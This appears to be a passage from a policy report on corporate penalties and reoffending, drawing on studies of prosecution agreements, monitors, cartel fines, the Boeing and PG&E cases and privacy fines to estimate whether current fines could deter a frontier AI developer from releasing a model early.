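A large company can be prosecuted again even when a fine has reduced its offending. If each business unit has a 1 percent chance per year of committing an offence that leads to prosecution, a company with one unit has about a 10 percent chance of at least one prosecution over ten years. A company with 20 units has an 87 percent chance, although its employees behave equally well. If a fine then halves the risk in every unit, the large company still has a 63 percent chance of another prosecution within ten years. It would probably be counted as a repeat offender, even though the fine had prevented half of its expected offences.

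This could explain much of the difference in size between repeat and one-time offenders. Lund and Sarin mention this explanation, and also that prosecutors may prefer to pursue famous companies. Monaco made a related point in her speech, saying that prosecutors should compare a company in a heavily regulated industry with similar companies before treating its record as unusual.

A company may also be prosecuted after a penalty for crimes it committed before it. HSBC is one of Lund and Sarin's main examples of a company that punishment failed to deter. In 2012 the bank paid $1.9 billion and received a deferred prosecution agreement after admitting that it had helped to launder money for drug cartels. It made further agreements over currency trading in 2018 and tax evasion in 2019. But according to the bank's admissions, the trading offences took place in 2010 and 2011, and the tax offences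 between 2000 and 2010. Both came before the 2012 penalty, so the later cases do not show that the penalty failed.

Small companies may also look better behaved than they are, because a company that goes bankrupt or is bought by a rival can no longer reoffend under its own name. A fine of 17 percent of assets might lead to either outcome. Every count misses undiscovered offences, so the true rate of reoffending could be higher than any of these figures.

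### Deferred prosecution compared with guilty pleas

A better test is to compare companies that received different punishments. *Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* (Shirley, 2023) covers 212 settlements between US public companies and federal prosecutors from 2001 to 2018, including 127 deferred or non-prosecution agreements and 85 guilty pleas. The main tests used settlements from 2003 to 2016 and measured how each company's conduct changed after its first settlement, controlling for general trends and lasting differences between companies. Shirley dated crimes by when the company committed them, which avoids the problem in the HSBC example.

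The table gives the estimated change in the chance that a company misbehaved in a given year.

| Type of misconduct | After an agreement | After a guilty plea | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that led to federal prosecution | Down 14 points | Up 2 points | Yes |
| Accounting misconduct that led to SEC action | Down 8 points | No change | No |
| Violation of federal, state or local regulations | Up 7 points | No change | No |

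Shirley concludes that agreements deter serious crime better than guilty pleas do, possibly because they require companies to reform, but that companies with agreements go on to commit more regulatory violations. The evidence for that increase is weak. The 7-point rise is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but narrowly misses the usual 5 percent level, and the gap between companies with agreements and those that pleaded guilty could easily be due to chance. Among companies that had committed financial crimes, regulatory violations rose after both kinds of settlement, by 9 points after an agreement and 15 after a guilty plea.

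The fall in serious crime is also weaker evidence that settlements work than it appears. Every company in the sample had committed a crime before its settlement, because that is how it entered the sample, so its record would tend to improve afterwards even if the settlement had no effect. Companies that pleaded guilty should show the same automatic improvement, but the two groups had committed different crimes. Agreements settled 38 of the 43 foreign bribery cases, while guilty pleas settled 30 of the 34 environmental ones. A five-year bribery scheme puts five years of crime on a company's record before its settlement, while an illegal discharge of waste may add only one, so the record of the company that paid bribes has more room to improve.

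When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, the advantage of agreements disappeared. The estimated chance of another crime fell by 18 percentage points after an agreement and 21 after a guilty plea. But only 18 of the 111 financial cases ended in guilty pleas, so the estimate for guilty pleas is very uncertain.

Misconduct also takes time to discover. Shirley estimated that punishment usually comes two to four years after the misconduct ends, and the data end in 2018. A company that settled in 2015 and soon began a new fraud could still appear to have reformed.

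The two groups paid similar fines, averaging $71 million for agreements and $88 million for guilty pleas. The comparison therefore offers some evidence about whether a conviction, or the reforms that come with an agreement, affects reoffending, but almost none about whether a larger fine would have worked better. Negotiated fines may not track wrongdoing closely, since *DPA Discounts* (Haugh and McCartney, 2024) found a nearly uniform 25 percent discount in foreign bribery agreements, however culpable the company.

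### What happens when the monitor leaves

*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) examines 193 agreements with public companies between 2001 and 2019. A third of the agreements required an independent monitor to work inside the company. The paper compares companies with and without monitors, counting all recorded violations, including environmental and employment ones.

While a monitor was on site, companies committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than companies without one. The average company had 46 violations over the whole period, so the reduction amounts to 8 to 12 violations. After the monitor left, violations returned to their level before the agreement.

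This is stronger evidence than a count of repeat offenders. The two groups had similar trends before their agreements, and the result held when Gallo and colleagues matched companies with similar characteristics and agreements with similar wording. Administrations also differed in their attitudes to monitors, so whether a company got one depended on politics as well as its conduct. Violations changed both when monitors arrived and when they left, which supports the explanation that monitors affected them.

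Shirley found no clear extra benefit from monitors, but measured new federal crimes, which are much rarer than regulatory violations. A monitor might prevent many small violations without detectably reducing the few that lead to prosecution.

Monitors have drawbacks that would matter to an AI company. Gallo and colleagues estimated that a monitor costs a company about 2 percent of its net income, and found that companies with monitors became less innovative, as measured by their patents. Unlike the fall in violations, the drop in innovation lasted after the monitor left.

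Agreements may harm companies in other ways. *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, a preliminary paper by De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), compared 109 companies that had agreements to 496 that the government prosecuted. After three years, shareholders' returns were 21 percentage points lower at the companies with agreements, and sales growth and employment growth were each about 11 points lower.

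These results are evidence against the idea that agreements let companies off lightly, but they do not measure reoffending. Companies with agreements might have done worse because reform was expensive, because they had given up profitable illegal business, or because they were in more trouble to begin with. If agreements cost shareholders this much, a board has a reason to avoid a second one, but it may not know the cost when it first decides to break the law.

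### Who gets an agreement and who gets watched

When prosecutors choose agreements, they consider whether a company reported its own misconduct, cooperated with investigators and had already begun to reform. A company that did all three might have behaved better afterwards whatever the terms of the settlement. Prosecutors do not publish their reasons in each case, so Shirley could not fully control for these factors and describes the results as associations, not proof that the agreements changed conduct.

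Agreements also tend to go to larger companies, which have more chances to offend. About 70 percent of the 4,946 corporations that the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and only about 6 percent had 1,000 or more, according to Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*. A simple comparison of reoffending rates would therefore make agreements look worse than convictions even if they worked equally well.

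Closer observation can make a company's record worse while its conduct improves. Suppose a company commits ten violations a year and regulators discover 20 percent, so two appear on its record. After a settlement it commits six, but regulators discover half, so three appear. Recorded violations rise by 50 percent, although actual violations fall by 40 percent. This could explain some of the extra regulatory violations that Shirley found after agreements.

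Regulators could also look less closely at a company that already has a monitor, which would make monitors seem more effective than they are. Gallo and colleagues checked this for companies subject to environmental inspections and found no drop in inspections while monitors were in place.

Company size and closer observation make reoffending look more common than it is, while undiscovered crime and the selection of cooperative companies make it look less common. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these biases. The finding about monitors is the most secure because it is based on how the same companies changed when outside supervision began and ended.

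### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing case is closer to a frontier developer's decision than most of the cases in these studies, because it involved the safety of a new product that a company was rushing to sell against a rival. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus began winning orders for a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required that training.

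The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who worked on pilot training and manuals, learned that the software could operate in a much wider range of conditions than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) understood. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about this. The FAA left the software out of its report on pilot training and did not require simulator sessions.

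The software contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met its conditions. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for relatives of the people killed in the crashes and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. It also had to improve its compliance programme and report on its progress. The department did not require an independent monitor, saying that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it.

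The penalty equalled what Boeing was estimated to have saved by avoiding simulator training, so it could deter only a company that was certain to pay. Boeing's other losses were much larger; in January 2020 it estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. If the people who misled the FAA had expected the crashes, the commercial losses alone would have been reason enough to stop. A larger fine for the deception might still have helped, because it would have applied even if no plane had crashed.

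On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to create and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing disputed this.

The finding of breach concerned Boeing's compliance programme, not the missing bolts, so it did not mean that the company had repeated its original crime. But the agreement was meant to change how Boeing controlled its own conduct, and three years later prosecutors judged that it had not done so.

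Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. Under the deal, it would have paid another $243.6 million, spent $455 million on safety and compliance, and accepted an independent monitor for three years. In December, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, objecting to the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising Boeing.

The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, chose not to go to trial. In May 2025 it offered Boeing a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including the second $243.6 million penalty, $444.5 million more for the victims' families and the same $455 million for safety and compliance. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Many of the families objected. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request, though he disagreed with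 the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

Private claims continued after the criminal case ended. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that shareholders could not proceed as a class with their claim that Boeing had put profit ahead of safety before the 2024 blowout.

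Boeing's case supports critics who say that prosecutors hesitate to use their strongest threat against an important company. The department found a breach, which it rarely does, and Boeing still avoided a conviction. Yet the breach doubled Boeing's criminal penalty and led to hundreds of millions of dollars in further spending. Counts of reoffending based on second prosecutions would miss this breach, because Boeing faced a single charge from 2021 to 2025.

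A conviction and a monitor do not guarantee safety either. *The Cost of Doing Business* (2020), an earlier draft of Lund and Sarin's study, describes the California utility PG&E, whose gas pipeline exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of multiple felonies in 2016, and it received the maximum fine of $3 million and five years of probation under a monitor. Less than two years after the sentence, its power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people. The fire left PG&E with an estimated $30 billion in liabilities, and it sought bankruptcy protection.

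The $3 million fine was trivial for a company of PG&E's size, so supporters of large fines would not have expected it to work. It equals the maximum that New York and Illinois will allow for a repeated violation of their AI safety laws. But PG&E had much more than $3 million to lose from a disaster, and that did not prevent the fire. Gas pipelines and power lines are different hazards, and a company can improve one while neglecting the other.

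### A frontier developer's first fine

The studies of reoffending do not measure how likely a developer would be to break the law again after its first fine, because the companies in them had faced criminal charges, and many had agreed to reforms or knew that prosecutors could revive the case. A developer fined under SB 53 would face a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation and no pending criminal charge. If companies sometimes reoffend after much harsher treatment, it would be unwise to expect a fine of that size to deter a developer by itself.

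A first fine could change the developer's estimate of its chance of having to pay for a violation. If that estimate rose from 20% to 40%, the fine needed to offset a $200 million head start would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. An EU fine on a large developer might approach that amount, but California's maximum is $1 million. A first fine could instead reassure the company if it had feared a worse penalty.

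A developer might release several models a year and update them more often, so it has many chances to breach its framework. Asking whether it ever reoffends would make almost any penalty look like a failure. A regulator would learn more by comparing how often the developer skipped required safety work, per model deployed, before and after the fine. It would also have to allow for the closer scrutiny the developer would probably face after being caught.

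Research on monitors suggests that the terms attached to a first fine may matter more than the fine itself. A developer that agreed to let outsiders check its safety work for two years would probably behave better during those two years. The evidence gives little reason to expect the improvement to last after the checks ended, when the developer would still face the same pressure from rivals.

All of these studies also follow companies that regulators or prosecutors had already caught, so their data can't show whether a fine deterred other companies, which it might do even if it failed to reform the company that paid it. There are only a few frontier developers, and all of them would probably study the first serious penalty closely. To detect deterrence, researchers would need to know how often the other developers broke their frameworks before and after the fine, including violations that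 no regulator acted on. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could provide some of that information.

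## How far do actual fines fall short?

Companies may reoffend because they usually gain more from breaking the law than they lose in fines. To check, we need to know how much a violation earned and how likely a fine was. Economists have estimated both for price-fixing cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to charge higher prices.

A cartel's gain comes from the overcharge, the amount by which its price exceeds the competitive price. Customers pay the overcharge, so the cartel's members gain roughly what their customers lose, and the break-even fine is close to the optimal penalty. With frontier AI, the break-even fine and the optimal penalty could differ greatly, which is one reason to treat cartels as a guide to how regulators set fines but not to how large AI fines should be.

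### American cartels

In *Does Crime Pay?*, Connor and Lande (2019) compared the penalties on 75 cartels in the United States with the optimal penalty for each. Besides company fines, they counted fines on individuals, damages paid to customers who sued, and time in prison or under house arrest, which they valued at $6 million a year. They assumed a cartel had a 25 to 30 percent chance of discovery and conviction, although many published estimates of detection are as low as 10 percent.

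The penalties came to 16 to 21 percent of the optimal level when Connor and Lande used mean overcharges, and 9 to 12 percent when they used medians. Only two of the 75 cartels received penalties near or above the optimal level, and half received less than a tenth of it.

These percentages depend on the assumed chance of punishment, but dividing them by that chance gives the penalties as a share of the overcharge. If penalties were 9 percent of the optimal level at a 25 percent chance, they were 36 percent of the overcharge (0.09 divided by 0.25). The highest result, 21 percent at a 30 percent chance, gives 70 percent of the overcharge. On average, the cartels would therefore have made money even if they had been certain of getting caught. At a 10 percent chance, the same penalties would be only about 4 to 7 percent of the optimal level.

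Connor and Lande found that valuing a year in prison at $60 million instead of $6 million would not significantly change their conclusions. In 48 of the 75 cases, nobody went to prison. However, prison sentences made up 85 percent of the penalties for the one cartel whose penalties probably exceeded the optimal level. Its members, who had exploited a federal programme that subsidised internet access, were sentenced to a total of 626 months.

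The comparison omits some costs to the companies, such as legal fees, managers' time and damage to reputation. It also omits some harm to customers, including the interest they could have earned on the money. Connor and Lande think the omitted costs to companies are usually small, but say they cannot prove it. Their sample is also old. It covers about half of the international cartels convicted in the United States between 1990 and 2005 for which complete data existed.

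### Reworking one cartel

Between 2000 and 2004, seven companies around Indianapolis fixed the price of ready-mixed concrete. Prosecutors put the affected sales at $391 million, while press reports of trial testimony put the companies' sales at $680 million, according to Connor and Lande.

They do not give this cartel's overcharge, but their median for national cartels that ended between 1990 and 2018 is 20.7 percent above the competitive price. At that rate, $20.70 of every $120.70 that customers paid was overcharge. On the prosecutors' sales figure, the cartel's gain over its four years was therefore

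$391 million × 20.7 / 120.7 = $67 million.

This ignores any sales that the companies lost by charging more, which would make the gain somewhat smaller.

Irving Materials, the largest offender, paid a $29.2 million fine, then a record for a domestic American cartel. The companies' fines came to roughly $35 million in all, and customers recovered about $60 million more by suing. The table compares these amounts with the break-even fine at different chances of punishment.

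| Chance of being punished | Break-even fine | Fines as a share of it | Fines and damages as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $670 million | 5% | 14% |
| 15% | $447 million | 8% | 21% |
| 25% | $268 million | 13% | 35% |
| 30% | $223 million | 16% | 43% |
| 50% | $134 million | 26% | 71% |
| 100% | $67 million | 52% | 142% |

The fines alone were too small to make price fixing unprofitable, even if punishment was certain. With damages included, price fixing was unprofitable only if the chance of punishment exceeded about 71 percent. If the true sales were $680 million, the gain was $117 million, and the companies would have profited even after paying the fines and damages.

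### European fines

Monnier and Combe (2011), in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, concluded that the European Commission's cartel fines were moderate overall, whatever the chance of detection. They were testing companies' complaint that the fines, which are much heavier than they once were, are excessive. For each of 64 cartels punished between 1975 and 2009, they estimated the fine that would take away the illegal profit and the larger fine that would deter a company expecting to escape some of the time.

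VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing?* describes a later study by the research institute Bruegel, which covered 73 cartels and €18.4 billion in fines between 2001 and 2012. It cites Monnier and Combe's view that the highest plausible chance of detection is roughly 15 percent. At that chance, a fine would have to be 6.7 times the gain to deter a cartel.

The Bruegel study used a fuller measure of the gain that allowed for lost sales. Suppose a company sells 100 units at €1 each and makes 15 cents on each, for a profit of €15. A cartel raises the price by 15 percent, and customers buy 30 percent less. The company now makes 30 cents on each of 70 units, or €21. Its extra profit is €6, about 7.4 percent of its new sales of €80.50. If the price instead rises by 30 percent and customers still buy 30 percent less, the extra profit is 18.1 percent of sales.

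The study applied these two rates to 63 cases in which the Commission had published the company's sales. The fine was less than the extra profit in 43 percent of cases at the lower rate and 81 percent at the higher rate. Those companies would have profited from the cartel even if they had been certain to be caught, unless they had other losses such as damage to their reputation. However, companies with published sales may not be typical, and the study applied the same two profit rates to every industry.

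### The critics' calculation

*The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2011) reanalyzed Monnier and Combe's 64 cartels and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that at least 65 percent of the fines were large enough to take away the illegal profit, and at least 56 percent to deter. It used smaller overcharges and handled the chance of detection differently.

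The overcharges came from work by the economists Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni. Published estimates are uncertain, and a few are extremely high. Studies that find a large effect may also be more likely to be published. Some methods compare a cartel's price with its costs, which can overstate the overcharge because companies in a concentrated market would charge well above cost even without a cartel. *Guiding Principles in Setting Cartel Sanctions* (Boyer, Faye and colleagues, 2019) reports that, after correcting for such problems in a database of 1,119 estimates, Boyer and Kotchoni put the average overcharge of effective cartels at 16.7 percent and the median at 16.2 percent. Connor and Lande had earlier reported averages of 31 to 49 percent and medians of 22 to 25 percent.

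Lower overcharges alone would not bring the American penalties up to the optimal level. If every overcharge in Connor and Lande's sample were a third smaller, the penalties would be 14 to 32 percent of the optimal level, up from 9 to 21 percent. If the overcharges were two-thirds smaller, the penalties would be 27 to 63 percent of it.

The treatment of detection matters more. Boyer and colleagues say that researchers often make the mistake of dividing a cartel's profits over many years by its chance of detection in a single year. If the chance is 15 percent a year, the chance of detection at some point in four years is

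1 − 0.85⁴ = 48 percent.

For the concrete cartel, dividing the $67 million gain by 48 percent gives a break-even fine of $140 million, while dividing it by 15 percent gives $447 million.

Allain and her co-authors also note that companies can leave a cartel at any time. Staying in the concrete cartel for another year earned its members about $16.75 million. With a 15 percent chance of detection that year, a fine above $112 million makes the extra year unprofitable. The same fine makes the first year unprofitable too, so the companies would never start. If the overcharge was 16 percent, the necessary fine falls to $90 million. The $35 million in fines would still be too small, but adding damages brings the total to $95 million, which would be just enough.

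So the same cartel can look badly underpunished or adequately punished, depending mainly on whether its lifetime chance of detection was nearer 15 percent or 50 percent. Nobody knows which, because researchers can estimate the yearly chance of detection only for cartels that authorities eventually catch, according to VoxEU. The true average must be lower, because some cartels are never found. If the yearly chance were 5 percent instead of 15, the $90 million would become $270 million.

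Even by the critics' estimates, many fines were too low to deter. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) studied the Commission's decisions from 2005 to 2010 and found that fines were high enough on average but varied widely. Boyer and colleagues report that in a later version, covering decisions up to 2012, between 20 and 70 percent of fines fell below the deterrent level, depending on the assumptions.

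The argument about leaving a cartel also applies less well to an early AI release. A cartel earns profit and risks discovery each year it continues. A developer could earn most of the value of a three-month head start before a regulator began investigating, and by then it would have nothing to gain from stopping.

### Prison, damages and leniency

Some lawyers and officials object to comparing fines with profits because fines are only part of the punishment. Ginsburg and Wright (2010) argue that raising company fines ever higher is the wrong response to weak deterrence. They think the total penalty should be just large enough to make price fixing unprofitable, and that the people responsible should have enough personal reason to avoid it.

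This is a fair objection to the European comparisons, which leave out customers' lawsuits. It is weaker against Connor and Lande, who counted both prison and damages. American law entitles cartel victims to three times their loss, but most cases settle for much less. In 71 cases that Connor and Lande examined, the median settlement was 37 percent of the overcharge and the average was 65 percent.

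Leniency programmes also complicate the comparison. The first cartel member to confess can avoid a fine, which lowers the total that the authorities collect. But each member must worry that another will confess first, so the chance of punishment rises for all of them. If leniency doubled the concrete cartel's chance of punishment from 15 to 30 percent, the break-even fine would halve, from $447 million to $223 million. That reduction would be far larger than the fine that one company avoided.

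An AI developer that skips a safety test has no co-conspirator who might rush to report it to the regulator. If it also faces no threat of prison or damages, a fine that is too small weakens deterrence more than it would for a cartel.

### Discounts in bribery settlements

When American prosecutors settle a foreign bribery case, they usually calculate a range of fines before agreeing on a figure. Comparing the two shows how much the company saved by settling. Haugh and McCartney explain how the federal sentencing guidelines set the range.

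Prosecutors begin with a base fine, which depends mainly on how much the company gained from the bribes. They then give the company a culpability score. It starts at five points, rises if, for example, senior managers took part, and falls if the company cooperated. The score sets the range for the fine, which is 0.6 to 1.2 times the base fine for a score of three and 2 to 4 times for a score of ten or more.

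The multipliers are based on the company's blame, not on how hard the bribery was to detect. If the base fine equals the gain, a fine of four times that amount deters a company only if its chance of having to pay is above 25 percent. For a fine of 1.6 times the gain, that chance must be above 63 percent. The guidelines could therefore produce fines too low to deter bribery even if prosecutors applied them without a discount.

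In practice, penalties usually fall below the range. Haugh and McCartney analysed 55 deferred and non-prosecution agreements since 2011. The penalty was below the bottom of the range in 44 of them and within the range in the other 11. The average discount from the bottom of the range was 24 percent, and the median was 25 percent. The base fine explained about 97 percent of the variation in penalties, while the culpability score had no statistically significant effect. In 16 of the 44 agreements that stated a base fine, the penalty was smaller than the base fine.

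The telecommunications company VimpelCom, for example, paid bribes to win business in Uzbekistan and gained $523 million, according to its agreement with prosecutors. Its culpability score of eight gave a penalty range of $837 million to $1.67 billion. Prosecutors took 25 percent off the bottom of the range for cooperation and another 20 percent for promptly accepting responsibility, although the score already reflected the company's cooperation. The penalty was $460 million, $63 million less than the gain.

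VimpelCom paid about $795 million in total, including the shares that went to other authorities, so it did not keep a profit from its bribes. But a penalty of that size would deter a company deciding whether to pay the same bribes only if the chance of incurring the penalty exceeded 66 percent.

Haugh and McCartney think prosecutors have come to treat 25 percent as a standard reduction, whatever a company did. Some of the uniformity could also come from official policy, which from 2016 allowed up to 25 percent off for companies that cooperated fully but had not reported themselves. Companies that reach agreements have usually cooperated. Discounts also encourage companies to hand over evidence, which can raise the chance of punishment for others. But neither point explains why very different companies should get almost the same discount.

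### Facebook and European privacy fines

Privacy cases are closer to AI regulation, because they involve large technology companies and often concern promises companies made about their own conduct. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, that barred it from misleading users about their privacy. In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking the order. At the time, this was by far the largest privacy penalty any government had imposed.

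Nobody has a good estimate of what Facebook gained from the violations. Its revenue from 2012 to 2018 was about $167 billion, so if the violations brought in more than 3 percent of that at little extra cost, Facebook gained more than the $5 billion penalty. If it had expected only an even chance of being punished, a gain of 1.5 percent of revenue would have matched the expected penalty. Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that companies could pay large penalties and still profit without changing their business model.

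The FTC collected the fine fairly quickly. It opened its investigation in March 2018, and a court approved the settlement in April 2020.

European regulators have had much more trouble collecting fines. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. By the start of 2026, the commission had imposed more than €4 billion in fines but collected only about €20 million, or half a percent.

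Most of the rest was tied up in court. Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay until a court has confirmed the fine, and an appeal can delay that for years. For example, the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021, and in 2025 the EU's highest court was still considering whether WhatsApp was allowed to bring one of its challenges.

The companies may still have to pay the uncollected fines if they lose their appeals, but delay reduces the cost. The largest Irish fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in May 2023, was about 1 percent of the company's turnover, a quarter of the legal maximum. If Meta paid it five years late without interest and earned 10 percent a year on the money in the meantime, the fine would cost it the equivalent of €745 million at the time of the decision.

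Large technology companies do sometimes face much bigger penalties. Meta's $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, for example, is five times the FTC's.

### Why the shortfall keeps recurring

Legislators often cap fines without knowing how much a company will gain from a violation. The European Commission can fine a company in a cartel no more than 10 percent of its annual turnover, however long the cartel lasted. The chemical company Solexis had a turnover of €256 million, so the cap cut its fine from €31 million to €25.6 million. A 2013 study by Allain and colleagues found that fines reached the cap in four of the 13 largest recent cartel cases. A cap protects companies from ruin, but extending a violation for another year may then add nothing to the fine. The EU caps fines for frontier developers at only 3 percent of turnover, and California caps them at $1 million regardless of the company's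 size.

Standard formulas can have a similar effect. The US guidelines for price fixing presume an overcharge of 10 percent. Connor and Lande want to double that figure, and even Boyer and Kotchoni's lower estimates, at about 16 percent, exceed it. But the formula also adds 10 percent of sales to account for customers whom the higher price drove away, so prosecutors start from 20 percent of affected sales. For the whole concrete cartel, that would have been $78 million, more than twice what the companies paid.

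Settlement then lowers the figure, as in the bribery cases. Connor and Lande speculate that prosecutors also accept low estimates of affected sales to get a deal, and leave customers' lawsuits to make up the difference. Customers' lawyers may be content with low fines too, because a low fine leaves the company more money to pay damages.

Regulators also reduce fines to spare employees and customers who did nothing wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Commission began to consider requests for lower fines from companies that said they could not pay. According to VoxEU, 45 percent of the companies it fined in 2010 made such a request, and slightly less than a third of those requests succeeded, so about one fined company in seven received a reduction.

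American prosecutors make similar allowances. In 2018 they agreed to a $2 million penalty for Transport Logistics International because a larger one would have endangered the company's survival. A frontier developer could almost always pay the fines in today's state laws. But if legislators raised them to the break-even level, a developer could argue that the fine threatened its survival, and a government that depended on its models might be reluctant to reject that argument.

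Finally, regulators have limited budgets. Small teams have a reason to choose easy cases and avoid trials, and they take longer over the cases they bring. In the period the Bruegel study covered, the European Commission took four to six years to complete a cartel investigation. Most cartels had already run for years before the investigation began, so a company could expect to pay any fine 10 to 20 years after deciding to join a cartel.

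Faster investigations would narrow the gap but not close it. The average fine per company was worth €20.3 million in the money of the year the cartel began. Halving the length of investigations would have raised that to €22.5 million, and instant decisions would have raised it to €24.9 million. A larger budget probably deters more by letting a regulator catch companies that would otherwise have paid nothing than by speeding up investigations.

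## Would current fines outweigh the gain from early release?

The gain from releasing an AI model early is harder to observe than a cartel's gain, which shows up in the prices its customers pay. A developer's accounts record its actual sales, but not what it would have sold by releasing later. The accounts still give a plausible range for the gain, which is enough to show that some fines are too small to deter.

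### Developers' revenue and spending

The table shows each company's results for July to September 2026, a rough estimate of its full-year revenue, and the largest EU fine it could face at that revenue.

| Company | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit or loss | Estimated 2026 revenue | 3% of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | $35 billion | $1.05 billion |
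| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $53 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion | $510 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | $13.0 billion | $256 billion | $7.7 billion |

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the quarterly figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) gives Alphabet's. Meta published its own (Meta, 2026). OpenAI's loss is adjusted. OpenAI counts only its share of some sales through partners as revenue, while Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud companies. The annual estimates assume that OpenAI and Anthropic earn a quarter of their latest run rate in the last three months of the year, that Meta hits the midpoint of its forecast, and that Alphabet's third quarter was typical.

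Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company calculates this figure by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions to a full year. Its reported revenue for the first nine months of the year was only $33.2 billion.

The difference matters because the EU bases its maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, while a delay costs the developer sales at the current rate. For a company with steady sales, a fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover equals about eleven days' revenue. For Anthropic, a $1.6 billion fine equals only about seven days' revenue at the October rate.

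Developers are also spending heavily. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That averages $194 million a day, or the equivalent of California's $1 million maximum fine about every seven minutes. Anthropic will owe much of this money whether or not its newest model is on sale.

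### Estimating the value of a head start

Suppose a new model wins its developer an amount G of new annual revenue in each month it is on sale. If the developer releases it t months early, its annual revenue is ahead by Gt when the lawful release date arrives. On average, it has had half of that lead for t/12 of a year, so it has collected Gt²/24 in extra sales. After that date, some of the lead disappears, because many of the early customers would have signed up anyway. Let s be the share that lasts through the following year, and m the share of extra revenue that the developer keeps after paying to serve the extra customers. The gain from violation is then

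g = m(Gt²/24 + sGt).

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New annual revenue won each month (G) | $1 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of the lead that lasts another year (s) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of extra revenue kept (m) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Effect on fundraising | None | None | None |

Under the central assumptions, releasing a model three months early adds $9 billion to the developer's annualized revenue by June. The developer has collected about $1.1 billion in extra sales by then. A quarter of the added revenue lasts for another year, bringing in $2.25 billion more. The developer keeps 40 percent of the total, or $1.35 billion.

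These assumptions are judgements, and the first is the most uncertain. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026), and the high estimate attributes all of that growth to one new model. But Anthropic warned in the same filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at both the end of September and the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

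The central estimate of $1.1 billion in extra sales over three months looks reasonable when roughly checked against OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. That revenue grew almost 50 percent to $10 billion, after growing 18 percent in the second quarter. If growth had stayed at 18 percent, third-quarter revenue would have been $7.9 billion, or $2.1 billion less. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, so the new models probably account for only part of the $2.1 billion.

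How long a lead lasts is also hard to judge. Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring, but a few months later Anthropic's growth slowed while OpenAI's recovered. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. If customers switch this easily, few of the sales gained from an early release will last.

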